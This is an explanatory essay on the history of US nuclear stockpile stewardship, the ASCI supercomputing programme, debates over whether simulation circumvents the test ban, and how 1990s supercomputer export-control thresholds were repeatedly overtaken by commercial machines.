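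It is less clear whether 2005 was on time. In 1998, Livermore's magazine gave 2004 as the target, and Science & Technology Review (2000) repeated that date. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASCI) Program Plan*, which covers the years from 2001, gives 2005 and puts full operational capability in 2010. Larzelere presents 2005 as the deadline from the start. At worst, ASCI was a year late. In a 1996 report quoted by Larzelere, Floyd Spence, who chaired the House National Security Committee, said the job would normally take three decades.

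ASCI's budget rose from $85 million in fiscal year 1996 to $747 million in 2001, and for several years Congress gave it more than the president had requested. ASCI spent $5.2 billion over its first ten years, about 15% of it on machines and more than 80% on people. Route Fifty's *Supercomputing's next frontier strains software* (1999) reports that ASCI was then spending $100 million a year on adapting old programs to run across thousands of processors. Stockpile stewardship as a whole, including the experiments, cost about $4.5 billion a year in its first decade.

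### Why did the requirement keep growing?

El Capitan shows how much the computing requirement has grown. ITIF's *A New Frontier* (2022) predicted that it would arrive in 2023 with a speed of 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It arrived a year later and took first place on the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2024, with 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack. It contains about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, which puts it slightly above the top of the 2026 memo's range for one human brain emulation.

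The calculation that Christensen and McMillan specified in 1994 requires about 6 × 10^19 operations in total. El Capitan would finish it in about 35 seconds at its Linpack speed. The laboratories could have stopped buying faster machines long ago if that calculation had covered everything they needed.

According to the programme, 100 teraFLOP/s was only ever the beginning, and there is good evidence for this. In 1998, seven years before Purple, Science & Technology Review called it an "entry-level" capability and not the final goal. The Department of Energy's history describes three phases: coarse three-dimensional simulations, then finer ones with improved physics, and then a much longer phase in which the models would be based fully on basic science. An assessment also takes more than one successful simulation. Analysts want to simulate the same explosion many times with slightly different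 inputs, to see how much the result depends on things they are unsure of.

The work has also grown. The history, published in 2022, reports five warhead modifications and life extensions under way at once, the most NNSA has ever had. Factories can no longer reproduce some original manufacturing processes, so scientists have to work out whether a substitute part will behave like the old one. By 2030, several weapons will have plutonium parts more than 50 years old. The programme also expects to help develop new weapons, possibly very different from the current ones.

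Sceptics have drawn other conclusions from the same record. Spence's 1996 report used the directors' figures to argue against the programme. Sandia's director had testified that scientists still did not understand the basic physics of some aspects of a nuclear explosion, and Spence questioned whether anyone could simulate them at all. On that view, a requirement that keeps rising is a sign that computers cannot really replace tests.

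A more cynical explanation is that the laboratories wanted the computers first and found the reasons later. Some of the history supports it. Frank Bobrowicz of Los Alamos proposed making simulation the driving force of weapons science in 1991, when the United States was still testing. In a first proposal in late 1992, Christensen promised that a simulation programme would help to maintain Livermore's "unique role in the nation". The original case for the programme was also limited to looking after old weapons without tests, and did not include work on new ones.

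I think the cynical explanation is too strong for the early years, because the goal of 100 teraFLOP/s came from a specific technical problem and the later phases were announced in advance. It fits the later growth better. None of these plans named a speed that would be enough for the laboratories, so Congress could never have declared the job done.

### The owner, the suppliers and the threat

Simulation also had an office responsible for defending it, the energy department's Defense Programs office, which ran ASCI and became part of NNSA in 2000. Before ASCI, the laboratories had bought their own computers and competed with one another. Reis and Gil Weigand, ASCI's first director, put all three laboratories under a joint executive committee with one plan and one budget. This caused some friction. In January 1995 Weigand announced that the first big machine would go to Sandia, the laboratory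 that had depended least on nuclear tests, and that evening he phoned Reis to warn him to expect complaints from the other two directors. The arrangement has nonetheless survived largely intact, and David Nowak of Livermore, an early member of the committee, thought it gave ASCI a single voice in Congress.

The programme also needed suppliers. Nine computer companies presented papers at the 1994 Santa Fe workshop. By the following March, Larzelere writes, virtually all of them had closed, run into financial difficulty or come to earn most of their revenue from other products. ASCI responded by pairing each laboratory with a manufacturer: Sandia with Intel, Livermore with IBM, and Los Alamos with Silicon Graphics–Cray. In February 1998 it also awarded four companies more than $50 million over four years to develop faster connections between processors. Because the machines used mass-market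 parts, the companies could sell much of the resulting technology to other customers.

The programme was instrumental in IBM's recovery from near-collapse, according to a blog post by Turek, an IBM vice president, reprinted in *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective* (Russell, 2015). Intel left the supercomputer business within about a year of delivering ASCI Red, because it was competing with the customers for its own chips. The partnerships gave several large companies a reason to want the programme to continue, but it is hard to show that this affected the budget. Larzelere instead credits ASCI's clear message about national security.

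The threat of renewed testing probably did more to sustain the programme, because it gave people on both sides of the test ban debate a reason to fund it. Supporters of the ban needed simulation to work, since its failure would be the best argument for testing. Those who wanted to keep the option of testing stood to gain too, because simulation would, according to the programme plan for 2001, help the laboratories design better tests and learn more from each one. ASCI's budget continued to rise after the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, which suggests that Congress cared more about the arsenal than about the treaty.

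But the threat of a return to testing works only while most of the government wants to avoid testing. A president who wants to test for other reasons, such as matching Russia and China, does not need simulation to fail first.

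## Did permitted simulation become a way round the test ban?

In August 1997, less than a year after the United States signed the test ban treaty, an American environmental group accused the government of planning to design new nuclear weapons by computer. The group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), made the accusation in *End Run*, a report on the "Green Book", the internal plan for stockpile stewardship. NRDC had sued the Department of Energy to get a declassified copy of the plan.

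### The charge

Matthew McKinzie, who co-wrote NRDC's report, accused the government of bad faith. Ending explosions was supposed to stop weapons from improving, but the laboratories were acquiring tools that might let them improve weapons anyway. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Report Alleges US Nuclear Weapons Design Programme* (1997) quotes NRDC's introduction to *End Run*, which says the programme would free weapons design from "the shackles of a politically burdensome, easily-observable, nuclear-test-based empiricism". NRDC did not say that the United States had broken the treaty. McKinzie said that only an underground explosive test could violate the treaty's letter, according to RFE/RL's *Report Says U.S. Working On New Nuclear Designs* (1997).

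A second NRDC report, *Explosive Alliances* (January 1998), dealt with ASCI. NRDC accepted that the laboratories wanted the new programs ready before their veterans of nuclear testing retired. But in a passage quoted in *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, it argued that the next generation of American designers would more plausibly use the programs to change the nuclear parts of weapons than to maintain old ones.

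NRDC also worried about what other countries would learn. Stephen Younger, who ran nuclear weapons technology at Los Alamos, wanted his scientists to publish and speak at conferences so that foreign scientists would see how capable they were and outside reviewers could do some of the checking that tests used to do. Paine and McKinzie (1998), in *Does the U.S. Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship Program Pose a Proliferation Threat?*, replied that this would spread knowledge of thermonuclear weapons. They cited a 1997 physics meeting at which a Livermore scientist compared laser measurements of beryllium with data from nuclear tests. The measurements agreed with the test data, and he published the comparison, which made public a small part of what the United States had learned from its nuclear tests.

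India objected that a ban on explosions alone favoured countries with advanced laboratories. In June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament that India would accept no restraint on its capability while other countries refused to commit to eliminating their weapons. India tested in 1998, and Issues in Science and Technology says India cited the American programme as one justification. India also had nuclear-armed rivals, so it is hard to know how much the programme influenced its decision to test.

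### The replies

A Department of Energy spokeswoman acknowledged that the Green Book covered the ability to design replacement warheads. She said that all of this was consistent with the treaty and that the programme aimed to avoid a return to testing. Robert Bell, President Clinton's arms control adviser, said the United States was not developing any new types of warhead.

Bell had made a bigger concession a year earlier, near the end of the treaty negotiations. The Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* quotes him as accepting that the treaty's effect "will be to rule out opportunities to create new weapon types". Article I does not state this, but Bell was speaking for the administration, so it is fair to judge the programme by his statement as well as by the treaty.

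Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy atomic minister, unexpectedly defended the Americans. He said he knew they had a new bomb that burrowed into the ground before exploding. He called it an upgrade, because the nuclear warhead inside was unchanged, and said the treaty allowed it. He added that Russia was free to upgrade its weapons too.

The critics also asked why anyone would need such powerful computers to maintain old weapons. An article in Issues in Science and Technology pointed out that computers worth perhaps $10,000 at 1999 prices had been enough to design every weapon in the arsenal. In 1992, when the laboratories were still designing and testing, their weapons calculations would have kept about five Cray Y-MPs busy all year. By 1999 they were doing 1,400 times as much. The article argued that the laboratories could replace a cracked part without calculating the effect of the crack.

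John Hopson, who managed weapons computing at Los Alamos, told a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1996 that simulating an ageing weapon was probably harder than designing a new one. A designer can choose a symmetrical shape and well-understood materials, but can't control how the weapon ages, and factories can't always make identical replacement parts. Hopson's argument justifies the computers, but it also implies that a laboratory able to simulate old weapons well could probably design new ones.

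Both sides could quote JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. In 1994 JASON warned that other countries might see the programme as an attempt to develop "ever more sophisticated nuclear weapons". In 1996 it said that the scientific work was important and had no foreseeable limit. In a January 1998 study it listed priorities for the next five to ten years, and most were ordinary upkeep: how explosives and plutonium age, how well the parts outside the nuclear package work, and what inspections of old secondaries find. It also said that the laboratories' plans lacked balance and focus. JASON evidently thought the work was necessary but was less sure that the laboratories were doing the most necessary parts first.

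### Did new weapons follow?

NRDC's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research and Development under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998) proposed a way to distinguish maintaining warheads from evading the test ban. Every warhead has a nuclear explosive package, made up of the primary, the secondary and the case around them. This package is the only part that engineers cannot fully test without breaking the treaty, so NRDC argued that changes to it were inconsistent with the intent of a test ban.

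The table applies that test to the main cases. A pit is the plutonium core of a primary.

| Weapon | Purpose of the work | Nuclear package | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-11 bomb | Reach deeply buried targets | Unchanged | Entered service in the late 1990s |
| Trident replacement warheads | Make submarine warheads safer and easier to maintain | One design reused an old pit and the other had a new one | Never built |
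| B61-12 bomb | Replace most older versions of the B61 | Refurbished from an older version | In service |
| W80-4 warhead | Extend the life of a cruise missile warhead | Refurbished, with some new materials and methods | In development |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead | Replace old warheads with ones that are easier to certify | New, but close to tested designs | Cancelled |
| W87-1 warhead | Arm a new land-based missile | Newly made parts that closely follow a tested design | In development |
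| W93 warhead | Arm submarines from the 2030s | New, drawing on deployed or tested designs | In development |

The B61-11 gave the United States a new military capability. It can break through three to six metres of rock or concrete before exploding, and the shock destroys targets hundreds of metres down. But NRDC agreed with Ryabev that the nuclear package was unchanged, so the bomb is poor evidence that simulation had replaced testing. Officials still promoted it as a success of stockpile stewardship. Ernest Moniz, then a senior energy official, said it showed that the laboratories could meet new military requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000).

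The work on replacing the Trident warheads supports the charge much better. In 1995 the Navy asked for possible replacements for the two warheads on its submarine missiles, and the laboratories worked on two designs. Livermore's reused an existing pit but had a different explosive around it. Los Alamos designed a new pit, with the explicit goal of a primary it could certify without a nuclear test. McKinzie noted that the Green Book itself called one of the replacements a "new design", which is hard to reconcile with Bell's assurances. The government had not decided to build either, and it later refurbished the existing warheads instead.

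The idea returned in 2005 as the Reliable Replacement Warhead. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reliable Replacement Warhead*, the feasibility study ran from May 2005 to November 2006, and opponents called the project an excuse to design new weapons and keep jobs at the laboratories. In 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design, mainly because it was more confident that design could be certified without a test. Congress then refused to fund further development, and the Obama administration ended the project in 2009.

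Stewardship research had already weakened one argument for the new warhead. When the programme began, many experts expected that helium from decaying plutonium would form bubbles, which would merge into large voids and weaken the metal. Scientists examined old pits, modelled the damage atom by atom, and made artificially aged samples by adding a faster-decaying form of plutonium. They found the bubbles but not the voids, Reis and colleagues report. In October 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most pits would last 85 years or more, so the United States had less need to replace its warheads soon. As of 2016, though, scientists still lacked complete data on how old plutonium behaves when explosives compress it as they would in a weapon.

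The life-extension programmes fit the original purpose better. According to the Department of Energy, simulation allowed Los Alamos to combine several versions of the B61 into one without a nuclear test, and let engineers fit the bomb to the F-35 before the aircraft was available. For the W80-4, designers use simulations to compare replacement materials without building a prototype of each. These weapons differ from those the laboratories originally tested, but more in materials and manufacturing than in basic design.

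Official aims have changed more than the weapons have. In a mid-1990s plan, the Department of Energy promised to maintain the arsenal "without new weapons development and production". By October 1997 a later edition of the Green Book referred to "new nuclear options for emergent threats", according to Los Alamos Study Group's *Disarmament Groups Force DOE to Release Portions of Secret "Stewardship" Plan*. The 2018 nuclear review rejected a rigid policy of no new nuclear capabilities. The department says in its history of ASCI and ASC that the programme is now moving to "fundamentally modified or new weapons".

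The W93 is the clearest example so far. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) described it as the subject of a multi-phase study of what the Navy will need in the 2030s. NNSA says its main nuclear components will draw on designs already deployed or previously tested, and that it will not need a nuclear test. But it is still a new warhead, and Bell had said the treaty would rule out new types.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales (2026), in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*, call the programme "a test-ban work-around". They argue that it gives the United States the benefits of testing and encourages rivals to build similar programmes. China, for instance, is building a laser fusion facility with an experimental bay about 50% larger than Livermore's. They think that the world would be most stable with neither testing nor large stewardship programmes, but that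 testing without stewardship would probably be worse than the present arrangement.

"Work-around" is too strong a word for the first 25 years. During the Cold War the United States built more than 70 types of warhead. From 1992 to 2020 it put no newly designed nuclear package into service, even though its simulations improved enormously. The end of the Cold War partly explains that restraint, and Congress explains the rest at least as well as the treaty does. The charge that simulation is a work-around looks stronger in 2026 than it did in 1997, because the government now openly wants new warheads. It was able to change its policy without amending the treaty or asking anyone's permission.

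### Why the programs still need old tests

A weapons simulation program has to be checked against experiments, and the laboratories can do this for many of its parts, such as how a metal flows under pressure or how X-rays pass through hot gas. But they cannot recreate the boosted explosion of a primary, which depends on everything that happened earlier in the implosion. NRDC quotes the Green Book as conceding that non-nuclear experiments do not adequately cover this stage. Permitted experiments also cannot show that the parts of the program work correctly together.

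Analysts therefore use the records of the 1,054 American tests. (The Arms Control Association counts 1,030, leaving out 24 joint tests with Britain.) They simulate a device that exploded decades ago and compare the results with the measurements. NRDC calls this "post-diction". If a program reproduces many different explosions without special adjustments for each, analysts have some reason to trust it on an untested weapon.

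How much they can trust it depends on how different that weapon is. Suppose a program contains one poorly understood number, which analysts have set so that the output matches twenty tests of primaries with shells 4 to 6 units thick. That setting will probably work for a shell of 5.5 units, but it may be badly wrong for one of 9 units, and no past test would reveal the error. Old weapons have a milder form of the same problem, as the National Academies point out, because they gradually become less like the ones the laboratories tested.

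Designers can partly get round this by building in more margin. Suppose a primary has to release at least 5 units of energy to set off the secondary, and the program's prediction could be off by 2. A design with a predicted output of 6 might fail, but one with a predicted output of 10 should work even if the program is wrong. Los Alamos took this approach with its Trident design, which it based on a review of past tests to find primaries with high margins. The laboratories can design new weapons this way if they accept cautious, possibly heavier designs that stay close to ones they have tested. A radically new weapon would be much harder. The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* describes fielding new warhead designs without tests as "more difficult, although not impossible".

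Countries that have run few tests have much less data to check their simulations against. Prager and Córdova Carrizales report 715 tests for Russia, 210 for France, 45 each for Britain and China, and fewer than ten for every other country that has tested. Such a country could buy a machine as fast as El Capitan and still have almost no explosions to check its simulations against. It could still build a simple fission bomb, as the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without testing the design. Paine and McKinzie explain that the test ban mainly makes it harder for new nuclear states to develop more efficient fission bombs, boosted weapons and thermonuclear weapons.

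American officials counted this as an advantage of the treaty, because it preserved the lead the United States had gained from testing. Openness is also an issue, because a state without test records can get them only through espionage, a gift from another state, or publication. Paine and McKinzie objected to a graph about beryllium for this reason.

### The opposite worry

When the Senate debated the treaty in October 1999, opponents argued that simulation was too weak to replace testing. Sykes, a geologist who had helped negotiate an earlier test ban, notes that senators repeatedly raised doubts about stockpile stewardship. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, all former senior national security officials, wrote to the Senate that the scientific case for maintaining the arsenal without tests "simply has not been made". They said the programme was too immature to judge, but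 did not say that it would fail.

James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, said the laboratory directors had acknowledged since 1992 that ageing was slowly reducing confidence in the weapons. He said stockpile stewardship might begin to halt that decline when it matured in about 2010, but nobody knew how far confidence would have fallen by then. The number of weapon types had also fallen from a Cold War peak of 24 to seven, so a flaw in one type would disable a larger share of the arsenal.

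Some of the scientists were nervous too. One at Los Alamos compared the work to crossing an obstacle course in the dark when your last glimpse of the ground was by a flash of lightning in 1992. Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, thought the laboratories could avoid fooling themselves about how good they were, but only with the new experimental facilities. Even so, by early 2000 he and the other directors had supported certifying the arsenal four years in a row.

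Reis blamed the treaty's defeat partly on procedure, because the Senate had never debated it together with Clinton's safeguards.

Later evidence has answered much of the 1999 criticism. At the programme's twentieth anniversary in 2015, the head of NNSA said it had taught scientists more about how weapons work and age than explosive testing could have, Physics Today reported. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore also presented it as a success. They had an interest in saying so, but the plutonium findings are a different kind of evidence because the laboratories had expected a problem and looked for it for years.

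Testing also never gave as much certainty as its supporters sometimes suggest. George Miller, a former director of Livermore, has written that tests never certified a weapon by themselves, because there were too few to cover the range of conditions it might face. Most American tests were done to develop new designs.

The renewed arguments about testing in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned Russia and China, not a fault in the arsenal. Brandon Williams, whom Trump chose to run NNSA, told senators in April 2025 that he would not advise testing and would rely on the scientific evidence. New warhead designs could change that judgement. Prager and Córdova Carrizales expect them to create pressure inside the United States for tests, because a warhead is harder to vouch for when it is less like those already tested.

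NRDC feared that simulation would be good enough to replace testing, while the senators feared it would not be. Both could be partly right, because the same program may be reliable for a refurbished B61 and unreliable for a radically new warhead. If the government keeps asking for weapons less and less like the tested ones, it will eventually ask for designs the laboratories cannot certify by calculation.

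### AI on the weapons laboratories' machines

The laboratories have also begun to use their computers for AI. Some of this work supports simulation directly. In 2020 the Department of Energy added AI and machine learning to the research it funds at universities for the weapons programme. In 2021 Los Alamos's magazine described a more modest use: AI would help to catalogue and search nearly 80 years of classified records.

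In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories to use. OpenAI had already trained the model elsewhere, and running a trained model takes far less computing than training one.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, does involve training. The order directs the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, then use the platform to train large AI models for science and build AI agents that can run parts of the research. The order covers the department's national laboratories, including the three that work on weapons.

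In October 2025 Los Alamos announced two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which it plans to use for both simulation and AI. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with Nvidia chips. Mission will be used for classified work in the weapons programme, and Vision for open science. The Department of Energy announced a much larger AI machine the same month, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, but it will go to Argonne National Laboratory, which does not design weapons.

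Even the existing machines are large enough to train a major AI model. If El Capitan ran at 40% of its 16-bit speed for ninety days, it would perform about 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which European Union law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. NNSA bought the machine to simulate nuclear weapons, but nothing in the test ban would stop the agency from using it to train such a model.

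## Why were the export thresholds for supercomputers overtaken so often?

American weapons laboratories could buy computers of any size, but export controls limited what many foreign buyers could get. Exporting a computer required a licence if its performance exceeded a threshold, which rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1992 to 190,000 million in 2002 because ordinary business machines kept reaching it. A compute cap would depend on a similar threshold.

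The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate their supercomputer exports, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). For seven years they controlled exports using a list that named the ten or so fastest models. American officials added new machines that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s, but they never published this rule, and manufacturers came to think that licensing decisions were arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public threshold of 160 million FLOP/s, the peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer. The two governments replaced the list with a numerical score in June 1991.

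Officials mainly wanted to keep supercomputers away from foreign programmes for designing nuclear weapons and missiles, breaking codes and tracking submarines.

### How did officials score a computer?

The score was called composite theoretical performance (CTP), and its unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It was meant to put every computer on one scale, from a desktop PC to a Cray. The Commerce Department published the formula in February 1992. It works in three steps:

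1. Find the rate of each arithmetic unit in the machine, which is the number of operations it can complete per second at best, in millions. A unit that handles only whole numbers gets credit for a third of its rate.
2. Adjust for word length, the number of binary digits in each number the unit handles. Multiply the rate by 1/3 + *W*/96, where *W* is the word length. A 64-bit unit keeps its full rate, and a 32-bit unit keeps two-thirds of it.
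3. Add the units together. The fastest unit counts in full and every other unit counts at 75%, because units that work side by side lose some time to coordination. Processors that don't share memory can lose more, depending on how fast the links between them are.

The Cray C90 was a leading supercomputer of the early 1990s. Its clock ticks 240 million times a second, and its floating-point adder produces two results per tick, so the adder's rate is 480 million results a second. The C90 uses 64-bit words, so the second step leaves that rate unchanged. Goodman and colleagues give the score of a one-processor C90 as 1,437 MTOPS, so the processor's other units contribute 957 MTOPS after their discount.

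A C90 could have up to sixteen processors. In each processor after the first, the adder also counts at only 75%, or 360, and the other units again contribute 957, which makes 1,317. Sixteen processors should therefore score 1,437 + 15 × 1,317, or about 21,190. The published score was 21,125.

CTP was attractive because anyone could calculate it from a specification sheet without running the machine. But it ignored most of what determines how fast a real program runs, such as how quickly data arrive from memory. Goodman and colleagues warned that two computers whose scores differed by tens of percentage points might be equally useful in practice. Some military uses depended less on arithmetic than on communication between computers, which CTP barely reflected.

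### The thresholds from 1992 to 2002

Until 1996 one threshold applied to nearly all foreign buyers. The Clinton administration then sorted countries into four tiers. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, describe them:

- Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, needed no licences.
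- Tier 2, which included South America, South Africa and much of South-East Asia, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had one threshold for military buyers and a higher one for civilian buyers.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could expect a refusal.

The table lists the thresholds that applied to everyone before 1996 and to tier 3 countries afterwards. The last column gives an ordinary commercial machine that reached each level.

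| MTOPS | Announced | In force | Buyers | Ordinary computer at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | June 1991 | 1992 | Nearly all countries | Silicon Graphics workstations, by early 1993 |
| 1,500 | December 1993 | February 1994 | Nearly all countries | Silicon Graphics servers, by mid-1995 |
| 2,000 | October 1995 | January 1996 | Tier 3, military | The same servers, before the rule began |
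| 7,000 | October 1995 | January 1996 | Tier 3, civilian | Business servers, projected for 1997 |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | By February 2000 | Tier 3, military | The same servers, before the rule began |
| 12,300 | July 1999 | By February 2000 | Tier 3, civilian | Server with two Itanium chips |
| 20,000 | February 2000 | August 2000 | Tier 3, civilian | Server with four Itanium chips |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | By December 2000 | Tier 3, all | Server with eight Itanium chips |
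| 85,000 | January 2001 | 2001 | Tier 3, all | Server with sixteen Itanium chips |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 | Tier 3, all | Server with 32 Itanium chips |

The Itanium, an Intel processor for business servers, reached the market in 2001. McLoughlin and Fergusson give 6,500 MTOPS for one Itanium and 190,000 for a popular server with 32 of them, so each additional chip adds about 5,900. The entries for smaller servers use that rate. The 2002 threshold matches the 32-chip server because, according to press reports at the time, the government raised the threshold so that companies could sell that server.

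Accounts differ on how the threshold changed in 1993 and 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the United States raised its threshold to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, while Japan objected and went only to 1,500. According to Goodman and colleagues, 2,000 was a proposal in a September 1993 report, the two governments settled on 1,500 that December, and the Commerce Department changed its regulations in February 1994. The second version is more likely, because Goodman and colleagues wrote only a year later and cite the regulation itself. A figure of 500 MTOPS also appears for 1993, but that was the figure used by CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to communist countries.

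Sources on later years also use "threshold" for two different numbers. One is the control-list level, at which the rules begin to apply to a computer, which was 6,500 MTOPS in 2001 and 12,000 from 2002. The other is the ceiling of a licence exception, a standing permission to export listed computers without applying for a licence. This is an exemption, because the rules still cover those computers. For tier 3 the ceiling was 85,000 MTOPS and then 190,000. The table gives the ceiling because exports to China or Russia needed a licence only above it.

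The tier 2 level rose from 10,000 to 45,000 before Clinton merged the tier into tier 1 in January 2001. McLoughlin and Fergusson give one intermediate level as both 30,000 and 33,000. It was probably 33,000, because the next increase started from that figure.

The tier 3 thresholds did not change for about four years after January 1996. The civilian one then rose from 12,300 to 190,000 in 25 months, doubling about every six months. Computers were not improving that fast, so the government was largely catching up with earlier improvements.

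The 1996 change also removed most of the licensing work. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress.

### When is a threshold worth having?

Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether any threshold could work. They argued that supercomputer controls rested on three premises: some important military problems require a supercomputer, some hostile countries can work on those problems, and supercomputers have features that make them possible to control.

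The premises imply that the threshold must be above the most powerful computer that governments can no longer keep track of, since a lower threshold would burden exporters without stopping anyone. It must also be below the computing power that the feared uses require. If computers that governments can't track become more powerful than those uses require, no threshold can meet both conditions.

To find the lower limit, they looked for "uncontrollable" computers, meaning those that would cost more to track than governments and manufacturers would tolerate. A machine was harder to control if it was small, cheap, numerous, easy to upgrade, and sold through dealers. They assumed that a successful model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market had developed.

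For the upper limit, they reviewed about 700 American defence applications and asked some of the engineers for the least powerful machine that would do the job. The engineers always wanted faster computers, so this was an unusual question for them, and the authors admit that the answers were rather subjective. The answers formed two main clusters. One began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included radar imaging and acoustic sensor development. The other began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear blasts by countries with test data.

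| Year | Most powerful uncontrollable computer (MTOPS) | Next cluster of military uses (MTOPS) | Room for a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 67% |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 46% |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 32% |
| By 2000 | Over 16,000 | None of those identified | None |

The last column shows how far the computing power needed for the military uses exceeded that of uncontrollable computers. All the figures after 1995 are projections. The gap shrinks because uncontrollable computers improve every year, while the computing power needed for a fixed problem stays the same or falls as programmers find better methods.

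Faster machines make new military problems feasible at the top of the range, but Goodman and colleagues doubted that these would sustain the controls. The most demanding nuclear calculations were by then about making weapons safer or replacing tests, which would matter less to a country that only wanted a working bomb. The computing power needed for a basic weapon was already impossible to control, as was the power needed for most of the other uses they examined. Many of those uses needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a Defense Science Board anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

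The government's new military threshold failed the same test as the old rules. Goodman and colleagues thought a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would last through 1996. The administration set the civilian threshold at 7,000 but the military one at 2,000, less than half the level Goodman and colleagues considered uncontrollable. When GAO asked, officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen 2,000. The low threshold may still have been useful because it made officials look more closely at individual sales, but it could not keep that much computing power from a determined buyer.

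The follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military uses needed fast computers, but it was increasingly hard to find one that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and dependent on machines that anyone could still control. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge of the licences, said when it released the study that the 1995 forecast for machines above 2,000 MTOPS had proved correct.

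GAO found no empirical evidence behind the 1995 study's claim that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study said that the cost of tracking such machines was no longer tolerable but did not estimate it, and its limit for how many machines a company could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. It also examined only American military uses, although it was supposed to assess what other countries could do. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data.

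These are fair criticisms of the lower limit's precision. They cast less doubt on the trend, which depends mainly on how fast commercial computers were improving, and that was easy to observe.

### Why did ordinary computers catch up?

Processors became much faster. In about 1989, a typical new workstation chip ran at 20 million clock cycles a second. By 1995, the best ran at 200 to 300 million and completed more operations per cycle. A single-processor desktop workstation could then match one processor of a Cray Y-MP, the machine on which Livermore's scientists based their 1994 estimate for weapons simulation.

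Manufacturers also began to put many processors in one machine. Silicon Graphics sold the first multiprocessor workstation in 1988, and its competitors followed from 1992. By 1995 some servers held up to 64 processors. Goodman and colleagues estimated that the performance of these machines had grown about a hundredfold in three years. Most buyers were companies that wanted to process orders or search customer records, so most of the demand was unrelated to the military uses that worried the government.

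Thresholds were particularly hard to apply to these servers because customers could enlarge them. In March 1994 a Silicon Graphics server cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could import the small version, which was below the threshold, then switch it off and plug in more processor boards. The manufacturer might never find out. As a possible remedy, the 1998 study discussed judging each computer by the highest score it could reach after upgrades. GAO asked government agencies whether countries of concern had enlarged American machines in violation of the rules, and the agencies provided no evidence that any had.

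Custom supercomputer processors were disappearing at the same time. A new processor cost billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only the PC and workstation markets were large enough to recover that cost. Supercomputer makers, including ASCI's suppliers, therefore bought the same chips as everyone else. By then a supercomputer differed from an office server mostly in the number of chips, the connections between them and the software, so there was no natural place to set a threshold.

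#### Clusters

A buyer could also avoid the threshold by connecting many small computers. Clustering needed only ordinary workstations, commercial network equipment and free, downloadable software. None of these parts could be controlled, and the government had no approved method for calculating a cluster's CTP.

Clusters did well on problems that split into parts needing little contact with one another, such as rendering an image by tracing rays of light, but badly on weather prediction, where each processor constantly needs results from its neighbours. Studies in the mid-1990s found reasonable gains with up to about a dozen workstations and little improvement beyond that. Goodman and colleagues therefore declined to base their lower limit on clusters, although they expected the technology to improve.

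By December 2000, GAO was calling the control system ineffective because it regulated individual machines and could not stop countries of concern from linking uncontrolled ones into clusters that exceeded the permitted performance. The government could have controlled the network equipment instead, but McLoughlin and Fergusson report the objection that other countries already sold it cheaply.

#### Foreign suppliers

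Foreign competition was the weakest of the explanations in the 1990s, although American companies often argued that if they could not sell a computer, a foreign competitor would. GAO found three Japanese manufacturers that competed with American ones worldwide, and one each in Germany and Britain that competed mainly in Europe. All three countries had export controls similar to the American ones. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

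Some tier 3 countries built their own machines. India had bought a Cray for its weather bureau in 1986, on conditions that kept the scientific community from using it. Frustrated by the conditions and the price, Indian engineers built the Param 8600, which combined commercial Western processors and reached a peak of 1.5 billion FLOP/s. They later sold Param machines to Russia, Canada, Germany and others, so the controls helped create a new supplier. But by 1995 Indian, Russian and Chinese machines had fallen behind Western business servers, and Goodman and colleagues expected them to stay months or years behind. Most of the equipment that overtook the thresholds was American, and American companies sold it in large numbers.

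### How did the government revise the thresholds?

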